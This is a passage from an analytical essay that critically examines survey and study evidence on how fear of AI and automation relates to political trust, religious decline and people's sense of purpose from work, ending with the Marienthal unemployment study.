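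People cast those votes before ChatGPT existed, so their 2023 beliefs about it cannot have caused those votes. Older beliefs about machines might have, but it is at least as likely that people's politics shaped what they expected of AI, or that their jobs and surroundings shaped both. The contrast between the two countries also suggests that pessimism about AI is not inherently tied to one side of politics. Its political leaning may since have changed in the United States, where, as Borwein and colleagues point out, the Trump administration has allied itself closely with major AI firms.

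Borwein and colleagues also told some respondents, chosen at random, about AI's potential benefits for different types of workers. This barely changed what they expected AI to do to the economy. Granulo is more hopeful and suggests, according to the University of Vienna, that targeted communication could change such beliefs and so protect democracy. Even if it worked, it would be a questionable remedy, because people who had believed the reassurance would have a new reason for distrust if AI did go on to replace many workers.

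So far the backlash is mostly a prediction. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

### A decline that began before modern AI

Americans' trust in institutions fell mainly before ChatGPT appeared. If fear of AI were a major cause, trust should have fallen mainly as that fear rose. Gallup has asked Americans about their confidence in institutions since the 1970s. The share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence, averaged over a fixed set of institutions that includes Congress, the Supreme Court, newspapers and banks, fell from 48 percent in 1979 to 27 percent in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 it was 28 percent.

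Concern about AI grew quickly between 2021 and 2023, according to Pew, but confidence in institutions hardly moved after mid-2022. Confidence had fallen by nine points between 2020 and 2022, when only about 15 percent of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete. The pandemic and the political conflicts of those years are more plausible causes of that fall than fear for jobs.

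Europe shows even less of a decline in trust that fear for jobs could explain. Jerg found no decline in workers' average trust from 2002 to 2018 in the countries where populist parties win many votes, although machines were taking over routine work throughout the period.

Older forms of automation could still have contributed to the American decline. To estimate the most that fear could explain, suppose that nobody worried about obsolescence in 1979, that 27 percent of all adults do today (the share Saad found among workers), and that worry halves a person's confidence. People who do not worry would then need an average confidence of 32.4 percent to produce the overall figure of 28 percent (0.73 × 32.4 + 0.27 × 16.2 ≈ 28). Fear would account for 4.4 points of the 20-point decline, or a little over a fifth.

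Each of these assumptions exaggerates the role of fear for one's own job. Americans were worried about automation before 1979, as the alarm of the 1960s shows. The assumption that worry halves confidence is an especially large exaggeration. In Jerg's data, the difference in political trust between a safe job and a doomed one was about 2 percent of the average. Worry about other people's jobs is far more common and could explain more, but most of the decline in Americans' confidence came before AI gave people much reason to worry.

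## Does automation weaken religion?

Religion has declined in many rich countries while robots and AI have spread. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue that automation is part of the cause. People turn to religion partly for practical help. They pray more when they are ill or short of money, and in many folk religions shamans predict the weather and choose cures. Once machines can do these things, people have less reason to ask God or a shaman for help.

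Earlier technology also solved practical problems, yet religion survived the industrial revolution. Jackson and colleagues think automation is different because people credit it with abilities that seem almost supernatural. In one of their smaller studies, a day-long seminar on AI made 76 business executives more likely to agree that AI and robots let humans "break" the laws of nature.

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart explain religious decline with existential security theory. They argue that religion appeals most to people whose lives feel unsafe, so people become less religious as their countries grow richer and more stable. In support, Jackson and colleagues cite research showing that people become more religious after wars and natural disasters.

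The two theories make opposite predictions about a machinist who expects a robot to take his job. If machines make religion less useful, he should pray less as he sees what the robot can do. If insecurity makes people more religious, he should pray more, because he may soon be unable to pay his rent. Both effects could also occur in the same man and partly cancel out.

Both theories, however, predict that a whole country will become less religious if it automates and grows rich. Comparing countries can therefore distinguish between the theories only if researchers can separate the effect of robots from the effect of wealth and security.

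### Robots in countries and cities

Jackson and colleagues first compared the number of industrial robots in 68 countries with responses to Gallup surveys of about two million people, starting in 2006. Gallup asked, "Is religion an important part of your daily life?" The share answering yes fell by about 3 percent per decade in countries with many robots (one standard deviation above the average) but barely changed in countries with few (one standard deviation below).

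These estimates hold constant each country's population, income per person, mobile phone subscriptions, access to electricity, and attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion. Data on those attitudes existed for only 49 of the countries. Phones and electricity did not predict religious decline, which supports the idea that robots have an effect that technology in general does not. But nearly everyone in a rich country has a phone and electricity, so these measures cannot distinguish Germany from Portugal. Income per person is also an imperfect measure of security, because two equally rich countries can treat people who lose their jobs very differently. Existential security theory predicts that religion would fade faster in the country that protects them better.

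An industrial robot is also a poor stand-in for AI. It is usually a programmable arm that welds or lifts things, and most people never see one. Jackson and colleagues reply that countries with many robots also use more AI. But they also expect automation to have less effect on religion where it resembles an assembly line, because people are less likely to conclude from such machines that technology can transform their lives. By that reasoning, factory robots should be among the machines least likely to weaken faith. The number of robots in a country may instead reflect something else that advanced industrial countries share, such as longer schooling.

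The second study avoided some of these problems by staying within one country. Jackson and colleagues compared growth in the number of robots in 110 American metropolitan areas between 2010 and 2015 with Gallup surveys of over a million people between 2008 and 2016. Areas with fast robot growth were no less religious overall than areas with slow growth. But religion declined faster there, again by about 3 percent per decade, while areas with slow growth showed no clear change.

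Percentage growth in robots is an odd measure of how much people encounter them. A city that goes from 10 robots to 13 has 30 percent growth, while one that goes from 10,000 to 12,000 has only 20 percent, although its residents are far more likely to work beside a robot. Charleston, West Virginia, had the fastest growth in the data, at 33.5 percent.

Jackson and colleagues adjusted for each area's income, population, unemployment and number of residents who had not moved house. They also tried to test whether areas with high unemployment lost religion at a different rate, but the statistical model did not converge on an estimate. This gap matters because unemployment was the closest measure of job insecurity in any of the five studies.

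### People who work with AI

In the third study, Jackson and colleagues followed individuals using the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, which has repeatedly asked the same people about their jobs and whether they believe in a God. They used its surveys from 2009 to 2020, and 69,021 people answered at least one of them. The researchers estimated each person's AI exposure from how important programming is in their occupation, according to O\*NET, an American database of jobs.

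Their results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of believing in God are the share of people who believe divided by the share who do not. If half of a group believes, the odds are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. An odds ratio of 0.55 would lower those odds to 0.55, which means that about 35 percent believe (0.55 ÷ 1.55).

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Believers, if half believed at first |
|---|---|---|
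| Different people, one standard deviation apart in AI exposure, no controls | 0.55 | about 35 percent |
| The same person at times of higher and lower AI exposure | 0.98 | about 49.5 percent |

In a group of 200 people, 100 of them believers, the first ratio would reduce the number of believers to about 71, and the second would reduce it to 99. Jackson and colleagues describe the first result as people being 45 percent less likely to believe in God, but 45 percent is the drop in the odds. The number of believers in this example drops by 29 percent.

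The two ratios come from different models and different samples. The larger effect comes from a model that mixes differences between people with changes over time and does not adjust for characteristics such as age or politics. Adding controls for income, age, gender, political conservatism and exposure to other sciences only raised the ratio to about 0.59. The smaller effect, which is statistically significant, comes from a model of 5,542 people who took part in at least six surveys. That model compares each person only with themselves, so its result is much better evidence that working with AI changes what people believe.

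The gap between programmers and other people may exist mainly because less religious people choose to become programmers. In the same data, people in jobs where medicine or dentistry is important were more likely to believe in God, by about as much as people in programming jobs were less likely to, but dentistry probably doesn't make people religious. Jackson and colleagues accept that career choice may explain part of their result, but point out that it can't explain changes within the same person.

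Jackson and colleagues also found that a person's AI exposure two surveys earlier predicted disbelief better than their current exposure did. They suggest that an AI-related job can weaken belief even in people who later leave it. That is possible, but most people stay in similar jobs between surveys, so it's hard to tell the effects of past and current jobs apart. This model also doesn't separate changes within people from differences between them.

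Programming is a rough measure of AI exposure. A web developer in 2012 would have scored high without ever using AI, while a translator who used translation software all day would have scored low. The surveys ended in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Jackson and colleagues defend the measure by noting that many jobs where programming is important also involve AI.

Even if the measure is sound, it can explain little of New Zealand's religious decline. Belief in God among participants fell from 61 percent in the second survey to 41 percent in the eleventh, though the sample also changed. The average importance of programming in their jobs rose by only about two points on a 100-point scale.

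For the fourth study, Jackson and colleagues went to an Indonesian food manufacturer that was introducing AI. They surveyed 238 employees, most of them Muslim, at weekly intervals. In the first week the employees reported how often they had dealt with AI and how committed they were to their religion. In the second week they rated the importance of God, prayer and their religious community, and reported how often they had prayed, read scripture or attended services. (The third week's survey asked supervisors about the employees' behaviour at work.)

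Employees who dealt with AI more in the first week were less religious in the second. The correlation was −0.24, where −1 is a perfect negative relationship and 0 is none. AI use therefore accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in religiosity.

Less religious employees might simply have taken up AI sooner. Jackson and colleagues reply that the link remained when they adjusted for religious commitment in the first week, and that the company was giving its workers more AI work in any case. But first-week commitment did not significantly predict religiosity in the second week, although devout people rarely stop being devout within a week. If the first survey captured so little of what the second one measured, adjusting for it could not remove much of the existing difference between employees. The second reply is also weak because the employees' reports included AI use that they had started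 themselves and informal use at work.

The surveys also asked different questions about religion in each of the two weeks. An employee could score lower in the second week because the new questions suited them less, so the study cannot directly show that anyone became less religious.

### Reading about AI

The fifth study is a randomized experiment, so it provides the strongest evidence of cause among the five. Jackson and colleagues assigned 1,371 people to read three short texts about either AI or other science. The AI texts covered ChatGPT, artificial X-ray images and farm equipment that exchanges data. The science texts covered a brain area involved in sign language, a link between vitamin D and skin cancer, and photosynthesis. After each text, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether it strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. These ratings are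 quite different from a measure of belief in God.

Ratings were 0.71 points lower for the AI texts. The difference was about one point among religious participants and too small to be statistically significant among the others. The 0.71 estimate adjusts for how impressive and technologically sophisticated people found the texts. Without that adjustment it falls to 0.43, which is still a clear difference.

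A devout woman can read about a chatbot and strongly disagree that it brings her closer to God without losing any faith. She would probably give the same answer about an ordinary instruction manual. Some believers may also see God's work in a plant, so the gap could have opened because the science texts strengthened their conviction while the AI texts had no effect. The experiment had no group that read neither set of texts, and participants did not rate their faith before reading. It shows that people find AI less religiously inspiring than biology, but it does not show that AI makes them less religious.

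The executives' seminar was a more realistic test. Jackson and colleagues randomly assigned executives to answer questions before or after it. Highly religious executives who answered afterwards thought prayer and attending services were less important at work than those who answered before, but they did not think belief in God was less important there. This fits the theory that AI reduces the practical uses of religion. However, only a few dozen people answered in each group, and someone could change their view of prayer at work without changing how they pray at home.

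The evidence makes it plausible that automation slightly weakens religion. The same pattern appears in very different settings, and the New Zealand study compares the same people over time. But the effect is tiny where the studies measure actual belief and best rule out other explanations.

### Fear for one's job

The five studies measured robots, occupations, contact with AI and reactions to texts about it, but none measured whether people were afraid of losing their jobs. A New Zealand programmer in 2015 had high AI exposure based on occupation, but very likely had excellent job prospects.

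The studies therefore cannot refute the prediction that fear for one's job strengthens religion. Suppose that after a city of 100,000 adults installs thousands of robots, 2,000 people start going to church because they fear for their jobs, and 3,000 stop because technology now solves problems they used to pray about. A survey would find 1,000 fewer churchgoers, which would suggest that automation weakens religion a little, even though fear had led 2,000 people to start going.

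Researchers could test the prediction by asking the same workers every year how likely they think they are to lose their job to a machine, and how often they pray. If workers pray more in the years when they are more afraid, existential security theory is right about them. Also asking how much they use AI would let researchers separate the effect of this fear from the effect of using AI.

Some of the evidence that Jackson and colleagues cite for their own theory points in this direction. In that research, people pray more and report more faith in God when they suffer financial hardship. Someone who expects to lose their wages has a milder version of the same problem.

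### Whether believers are more wary of AI

The link between AI and weaker religion could also arise because religious people dislike AI and avoid it. *God or the Machine?* (2026) examined this in two surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. In the second survey, of 411 religious Americans, more religious people were more likely to see AI as a threat. This survey also examined possible reasons, including the belief that God created humans in his own image and an aversion to "playing God". The results suggest that moral attitudes towards interfering with nature and people's sense of which social group they belong to both play a part.

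Jackson and colleagues found the same tendency in data from 20 countries and territories, but the correlation between religiosity and a favourable view of AI and robots was only −0.08. A person's religiosity therefore predicts almost nothing about their view of AI. They also compared how often Americans searched Google for "prayer" and for terms related to AI, and found that a rise in either could precede a fall in the other. If religious people keep away from AI, studies like the one in Indonesia will overestimate how much AI changes people's faith.

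However, religious Americans seem more willing than others to ask AI for advice. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues) surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds in 2025. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The pattern remained after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics.

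Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they ask for more moral advice in general. Zheng and colleagues measured how often participants consulted 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. This habit accounted for about 81 percent of the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots in the first round, and about 66 percent in the second. Religious participants were also more inclined to see chatbots as a moral authority.

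Part of this may come from people who tend to overestimate how often they do things. Participants reported their prayer, chatbot use and use of other sources on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", so these people would score high on all of them. The surveys also took place at one point in time, so they cannot show whether religion leads people to ask AI for advice.

Still, the result seems to count against the idea that AI takes over the functions of religion. If chatbots were replacing prayer, the people who consult them most should pray less, but in these samples they pray more. Zheng and colleagues conclude that AI adds to believers' existing sources of advice rather than replacing them. Jackson and colleagues could answer that their theory concerns practical problems such as illness, and that they expect religion to keep providing moral guidance. They based that expectation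 on people's reluctance to let machines make moral decisions, but the religious Americans in these surveys seem less reluctant than one might have guessed.

The polling firm Barna found both trust in AI and worry about it. Its *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) draws on an online survey of 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and a survey of 442 Protestant pastors a month later.

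| Response | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI to help with a sense of meaning or purpose | 54% | 6% |
| Would trust AI to help with spiritual growth | 48% | 12% |
| Worry about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |
| Worry about AI acting as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |

Practising Christians also worry about people losing their faith because of AI, with 73 percent saying so. Barna finds this combination confusing, but it resembles the gap between worry about the country's jobs and worry about one's own. The trust questions were about advice respondents would take themselves, while the worries were mostly about what AI might do to other people and the church. A father may be sure that a chatbot cannot shake his own faith but much less sure about his teenage son's.

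The trust figures also include people who would only "somewhat" trust AI, and people who say they would trust it may not rely on it after a death in the family. Still, the figures suggest that over half of practising Christians do not see AI only as a danger to their sense of purpose.

### American religion and its perceived influence

American religiosity has fallen a long way, but recent surveys suggest that the fall has slowed or stopped. Gallup's *Drop in U.S. Religiosity Among Largest in World* reports that the United States is one of only 14 countries, out of more than 160, where the importance of religion in daily life has dropped by over 15 points within a ten-year period since 2007. Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels* reports that a different measure, the share of Americans who call religion "very important" in their lives, has levelled off in recent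 years. Pew Research Center surveys show almost no change in religious affiliation since 2020, according to Christianity Daily's *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion* (2026).

Many more Americans than before think religion is gaining influence in the country. Gallup (2026) found this in May, and *How Americans Feel About Religion’s Influence in Government and Public Life* (Rotolo and Smith, 2026) found much the same a month earlier.

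| Percentage of Americans who | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say religion is important in their daily life | 66 (2015) | 49 (2025) | Gallup |
| Say religion is very important in their life | 58 (2012) | 47 (2025) | Gallup |
| Identify with a religion | 71 (2020) | 70 (2026) | Christianity Daily |
| Say religion is gaining influence in American life | 20 (2024) | 39 (2026) | Gallup |
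| The same, in Pew's survey | 18 (2024) | 37 (2026) | Rotolo and Smith |

The last two rows describe what people think is happening around them, and an atheist can agree that religion is gaining influence. Politics probably explains much of the change. Among Republicans, the share who say religion is gaining influence rose by 28 points in two years, twice as much as among Democrats. In Gallup's series, the share also jumps during national crises. It rose from 39 percent in February 2001 to 71 percent that December, after the September 11 attacks, and from 19 to 38 percent between December 2019 and April 2020, as the pandemic spread. Both times it later fell back. These jumps show only that Americans expect a crisis to make religion more influential, and not a return to faith, which would strongly support existential security theory.

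Between 2015 and 2025, the share of Americans who say religion is important in their daily life fell by 17 points. In Jackson and colleagues' comparison of countries, religion declined by about 3 percent per decade where robots were common. The United States has more robots than almost any other country, so its figure may be higher. Even if it were twice as high, and generously counted as 6 points, this rough estimate would leave 11 points, or nearly two thirds of the fall, unexplained by automation.

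The theory fits some other countries better than others. The largest fall Gallup mentions, 28 points, was in Greece between 2013 and 2023, but Greece ranked only 44th among Jackson and colleagues' 68 countries by number of robots. Existential security theory explains this fall better, because Greek unemployment was close to its peak in 2013 and far lower ten years later. By contrast, Italy ranked sixth for robots and lost 23 points between 2012 and 2022. The worldwide median has stayed around 81 percent since 2007, which fits Jackson and colleagues' view that countries are diverging and that religion is not dying out everywhere.

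Timing is another problem for the idea that AI is now driving people from religion. If it were, the decline should have sped up after 2022, when chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people. Pew's affiliation figures hardly moved in those years, but the share of Americans with no religion reached a new high of 24 percent in Gallup's 2025 surveys, after four years at 21 or 22 percent. An effect of AI could also take years to appear.

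Gallup attributes much of the decline in affiliation over the past two decades to generational change. Younger adults are less likely to have a religion and are gradually replacing older people who usually had one. This leaves less of the decline to be explained by adult workers losing their faith when robots arrive. Automation could still contribute through families. Jackson and colleagues suggest that when adults pray and attend services less, the people around them see fewer signs of sincere belief, which may lead to a broader loss of faith.

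Recent American data do not support existential security theory either. Fear of AI's effect on jobs has risen fastest among adults under 30, so under the theory they should be the first to return to religion. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (2025) found no clear evidence of a religious revival among young adults. Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, reported no clear evidence that any generation Pew can follow over time had recently become more religious. Worry about losing a job may be too mild to send people to church while they still have the job, or other influences may be pulling young people away from religion just as strongly. National averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

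### Religion, wealth and meaning

If automation weakens religion, it may take away a source of meaning that does not depend on having a job. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), by the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, used Gallup data from 132 countries. They found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, while people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Part of the reason was that people in poor countries were more religious. Religion still helped explain the difference after they adjusted for education, birth rates and how individualistic each country was.

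Rich countries have more money and good jobs, so a country can evidently provide both without giving its people a stronger sense of purpose. Oishi and Diener's results are weaker evidence on whether religion could make up for lost work. Most adults in poor countries work, often long hours to keep their families fed, so their sense of purpose may come from providing for their children as well as from their faith. For believers who regard their work as a calling, the two sources are hard to separate even in principle. A better test would compare religious and non-religious people in the same country before and after they lose their jobs. If faith protects the machinist's sense of purpose, his should fall less than that of a non-religious colleague who lost the same job at the same time.

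## How much purpose people say they get from work

About one in six Americans mentions work when pollsters ask what makes life meaningful. Yet seven in ten American workers call paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. The gap comes largely from how pollsters ask the question.

### Naming work and rating it

Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2021) asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 rich economies to say in their own words what gives their lives meaning. Family was the most common answer in most of these economies. In 16 of the 17, interviewers asked by phone, "What aspects of your life do you currently find meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying?", according to Pew Research Center's *Where People Around the World Find Meaning in Life*. In the median economy, 25 percent mentioned their job or career. In the United States, 17 percent did, according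 to Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 17% of Americans see their career as a source of meaning*.

Pew's question covers more than purpose. A man who finds his job satisfying because his colleagues make him laugh could give the same answer as a nurse who sees hers as a calling.

In late 2017, Pew also ran two surveys of Americans. One used an open question, and the other asked people to rate 15 possible sources of meaning and then choose the one that gave them the most. According to Business Journal Daily's *Where Do Americans Find Meaning in Life?*, Pew ran both because a fixed list may leave out important sources. A list might not include restoring old tractors, for example, but it reminds people of things they value and might not have thought to mention.

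In a survey published in October 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked US adults to rate the importance of different sources of meaning and purpose. Among workers, 70 percent said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, while 81 percent said this about their role in their family and 64 percent about their personal identity.

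Pew's 17 percent is a share of all American adults, including pensioners and students, while Elon's 70 percent is a share of workers only. About 60 of every 100 American adults have jobs. If everyone who names work has a job, the 17 people in Pew's figure make up 28 percent of those 60 workers. Elon's 70 percent would be 42 of the 60.

| Of 100 adults | Number |
|---|---|
| Have a job, name work unprompted and rate it highly | 17 |
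| Have a job and rate work highly, but do not name it | 25 |
| Have a job, but neither name work nor rate it highly | 18 |
| Have no job | 40 |

The different groups of people therefore explain part of the gap, and the 25 workers in the second row make up the rest. (The table assumes that everyone who names work would also rate it highly, and that nothing changed between 2021 and 2026. The pandemic may have pushed work out of some people's minds in 2021.)

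These 25 people are not contradicting themselves. If an interviewer phones the machinist and asks what makes his life meaningful, he may say "my daughters" and stop there, because few people recite a long list to a stranger. If the interviewer then asks how important his job is to his sense of purpose, he may well say "very". Rating one thing highly doesn't rule out rating others highly, so he could call his job, his daughters and the local football club all very important.

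He may also rate his job highly because of what it does for his daughters. Many workers seem to see their jobs this way, since 81 percent said paid work was important to their role in the family. Such workers name their families in the open question but rate their jobs highly for supporting them.

Pew's figure is therefore too low as an estimate of how many people get some meaning from work, and Elon's is probably too high as an estimate of how many depend on it for meaning. Neither measures how much meaning a worker would have left without the job. A teacher who rates her job as extremely important may rate three other things just as highly, while a warehouse worker who calls his job fairly important may have no other source of meaning.

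Open-ended questions can also steer people. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked American voters what people should do "to earn a living and feel like they have a purpose" if AI keeps taking over more work. The firm's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) reports that many suggested other work, such as caring for people or learning a skilled trade, while some questioned whether earned income should remain so central. Because the question was also about earning a living, jobs were the natural answer, so the responses are weak evidence that people struggle to imagine purpose without a job. Only about 1,000 of the 2,702 voters in the survey answered the question, and they were probably the ones with the most to say.

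### Agreeing that AI threatens purpose

In Elon's October survey, 65 percent of US adults agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took meaning out of their work. Respondents could agree with this without expecting AI to make work less meaningful.

Many Americans do seem to expect it, since 62 percent in the same survey thought most available jobs would be dull and unfulfilling. Only people who hold both beliefs predict a loss of purpose in this way. They could be as few as 27 percent of adults (65 + 62 − 100) or as many as 62 percent, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The two published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether most Americans make this prediction.

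The statement also concerns people whose jobs get worse, so someone could agree with it while thinking that people who lose their jobs will find purpose elsewhere. It combines purpose with dignity, so a person who expects AI to humiliate workers without leaving them aimless cannot answer accurately. Some people also tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads to them, which can inflate the share who agree in any poll like this.

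A forced choice avoids that last problem, because people cannot agree with both sides. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes the other Elon survey, which questioned 1,505 US adults between 14 and 18 May and came out in September. Respondents had to choose between two statements. Sixty-four percent chose the statement that "AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by replacing people in most tasks, and 36 percent chose the statement that AI will "allow us to find greater purpose and meaning in life" by freeing people from most *routine* tasks.

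Only the hopeful statement includes the word "routine", so the two statements describe different futures. An accountant might think losing her routine tasks would be a relief but losing most of her tasks would be a disaster. Her choice between the statements would then depend on how capable she expects AI to become, and would be weak evidence of how she thinks purpose works.

Ipsos (2026) got a similar result in June when it asked 1,533 people which of two statements was closer to their view, "even if neither is exactly right". Of these, 67 percent said AI would make workers' experience worse and 30 percent said it would improve it. The negative statement mentioned lost jobs and pressure to be more productive, but not purpose. The 64, 65 and 67 percent should not be treated as three measurements of one opinion.

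### How strongly people hold the view

A forced choice also counts somebody who leans slightly towards the gloomy statement the same as somebody who firmly believes it. Other questions from the same center allowed a middle answer. In July 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) surveyed 1,005 adults about AI's effects on human abilities and behaviour over the next ten years. Elon University's *Poll* reports that 42 percent expected the effect on identity, meaning and purpose to be more negative than positive, and 9 percent expected the opposite.

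| Question to US adults | Gloomy | Hopeful | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effect on identity, meaning and purpose be more negative or more positive? | 42% | 9% | 49% | Elon University |
| Are you confident that people will keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances? | 46% | 15% | 39% | Rainie and Anderson |
| Which statement is closer to your view: AI will undermine purpose, or help us find more? | 64% | 36% | 0% | Rainie and Anderson |
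| In five years, will AI make it harder or easier for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives? | 34% | 26% | 40% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |

The second and third questions are the best pair to compare because the same people answered both. Suppose that everyone who lacked confidence chose the gloomy statement and everyone who was confident chose the hopeful one. The 39 percent in between must then have split, with 18 percent of all respondents choosing the gloomy statement and 21 percent the hopeful one. On that assumption, more than a quarter of the 64 percent who chose the gloomy statement had not said they lacked confidence when they could give a milder answer.

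The forced choice therefore probably exaggerates how many Americans are convinced that AI threatens purpose. Among people with a definite view, those who lacked confidence outnumbered the confident by three to one, so the forced choice also makes opinion in this group look more balanced than it is. Instead of saying that two thirds think AI will undermine purpose, it would be fairer to say that nearly half of Americans doubt that people will keep their sense of purpose and few feel sure that they will.

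People who use AI are less pessimistic about its effect on workers. In the October survey, 30 percent of those who had used a large language model in the past week thought AI would make it easier for workers to flourish, 30 percent thought it would make it harder, and 33 percent expected both effects equally. Among all adults, 26 percent thought AI would make it easier and 34 percent thought it would make it harder.

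That comparison understates the difference between users and non-users, because most adults are users. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 65 percent had used a language model in the past week. If the share was the same in the October survey, only about 19 percent of non-users expected flourishing to become easier, and about 41 percent expected it to become harder. Using AI may reassure people, or hopeful people may be quicker to try it. Among users, 61 percent agreed that less meaningful work would deprive people of purpose and dignity, compared with 65 percent of all adults. So users seem to disagree with other people mainly about what AI will do, and much less about how important meaningful work is.

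### Other people's purpose and one's own

The forced-choice question was about "our" sense of purpose, and the confidence question was about people in general, so respondents could have answered both thinking of other people.

Rainie and Anderson also asked AI users how often they had certain feelings about AI. Only 5 percent felt useless always or very often, compared with 7 percent for obsolete and 45 percent for curious. Asked how AI had affected their motivation to learn new skills, 52 percent reported an improvement and 5 percent a decline. These answers show little sign of the personal crisis that one might infer from the 64 percent figure. But a curious user today could still lose his job and his sense of purpose in 2028, and people who feel useless around AI may avoid it and so be missing from these figures.

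Workers' views of their own careers show the same contrast. Half of those in the October survey were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills to their current job, and 40 percent were as confident that they would control their career path. Yet 52 percent of all adults agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. Fear for the country's jobs is similarly more common than fear for one's own. In Saad's report, 27 percent of workers worry that technology will make their job obsolete. To find out how many people fear for their own purpose, a pollster would have to ask whether they themselves expect to lose it.

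### Countries, incomes and jobs

The share of people in Pew's survey who named work as a source of meaning ranged from 43 percent in Italy to 6 percent in South Korea, according to BRINK News' *Where People Around the World Find Meaning in Life*. South Koreans work longer hours than people in most rich countries, so working hours are evidently a poor guide to whether people name work.

Work doesn't necessarily mean seven times as much to Italians, because differences in manners or in patience with an interviewer can look like differences in values. Suppose that people in two countries all regard work as their third most important source of meaning. If people in one country usually name three sources and people in the other usually name one, nearly everybody in the first country will mention work and hardly anybody in the second will.

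BRINK News also reports that people with higher incomes were more likely to name work. Better-paid jobs may be more meaningful, but people with low incomes are also less likely to have a job. If 80 percent of richer adults and 50 percent of poorer adults work, and 30 percent of the workers in each group name their job, then 24 percent of richer adults and 15 percent of poorer adults will name work. The gap would appear even if the jobs were equally meaningful. *What is Work For?*, which surveyed people in four countries, gives some support to this explanation because it found that motives other than money are spread evenly across incomes and between white-collar and blue-collar workers.

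The kind of work may matter more to people than the pay. *Many Gen Zers Missing Sense of Meaning or Purpose in Life* (Senseman, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 2,400 members of Generation Z, the Americans born between about 1997 and 2012. Of these, 79 percent wanted a job that mainly helps others or makes a positive difference to people's lives. Among employed adults who wanted such a job, 56 percent said they had one, 27 percent said they did not, and the rest were unsure. Women were more likely than men to have one (63 percent against 48 percent). Those who struggled most with money wanted such a job about as much as others did but were less likely to have one.

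### Young people and people without jobs

The same survey, from December 2025, asked young people about meaning and purpose, and 45 percent lacked one or both. Gallup counted people as lacking meaning or purpose even if they said it was "a little true" that their life had it, so the figure includes many people with a weak sense of purpose as well as those with none. About 34 percent lacked meaning and 39 percent lacked purpose, which implies that 28 percent lacked both, 11 percent lacked only purpose and 6 percent lacked only meaning.

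A single survey cannot show that the figure has risen, and Gallup did not ask the same questions of these young people's grandparents' generation at the same age. The survey is therefore not enough to blame AI, even though young Americans worry about it a lot.

Among adults in this generation, 39 percent said their life lacked meaning and 43 percent said it lacked purpose, compared with 22 and 30 percent of those still in middle or high school. Few of the pupils can have had more than a part-time job, so young people can evidently find life meaningful without earning a living. School may give them some of what adults get from a job, such as a timetable, company and deadlines. Alternatively, the adults may be lonelier or have more bills to pay.

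Young people's sense of meaning is more closely linked to whether they feel useful. Among those who strongly agreed that they make a positive difference to others, 93 percent found their life meaningful, compared with 22 percent of those who disagreed. People can be useful through a job, but also as a volunteer or an older sister. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because a depressed young man may see no meaning in his life and also underrate how much he helps his friends.

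Whether people without jobs report less meaning than workers depends on who they are. Some are retired or full-time parents and others are desperate for work, so an average across all of them can mislead. Suppose 75 percent of workers say they have a clear purpose. Among 100 people without jobs, 56 of the 70 who are retired or caring for children say the same, as do 15 of the 30 who are looking for work. Overall, 71 percent of people without jobs say they have a clear purpose, only four points fewer than among workers, but the job seekers are 25 points behind.

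Surveys usually find lower wellbeing among people who are looking for work, and their sense of meaning is probably weaker too. But the 25-point gap would not show that unemployment had caused it. If ten of the 30 job seekers had lost their jobs because of severe depression, and only one of those ten had a clear purpose, then 14 of the other 20 would have one, or 70 percent. The gap for those 20 would be only five points, but someone reading a survey that did not ask about depression would attribute all 25 to unemployment.

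## What losing a job does to a person's sense of purpose

People who lose their jobs usually become less satisfied with their lives, and studies that follow the same people over time support this well. The evidence that they lose their sense of purpose is much weaker, because few of these studies have measured it. The best-known account of what unemployment does to people comes from an Austrian village where almost everyone lost their work at once.

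### Marienthal

Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, depended on a textile factory that closed in 1929. Two years later, only one family in five had a member with a regular job. Most of the others lived on unemployment relief, which came to about a quarter of their former income.

*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes what a team of psychologists found in the village of that name from late 1931. The team had a rule that no member could be there only to observe, so they gave out second-hand clothes, taught dressmaking, ran a free clinic and joined the political clubs, taking notes as they went. They kept files on all 478 families, recorded 62 life histories and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day.

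*An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reports from the village's own records that library loans fell by half after the closure, even though people had far more time to read. People also stopped reading newspapers they could get for free and left political organisations that charged them nothing, so lack of money can't fully explain why they gave these things up.

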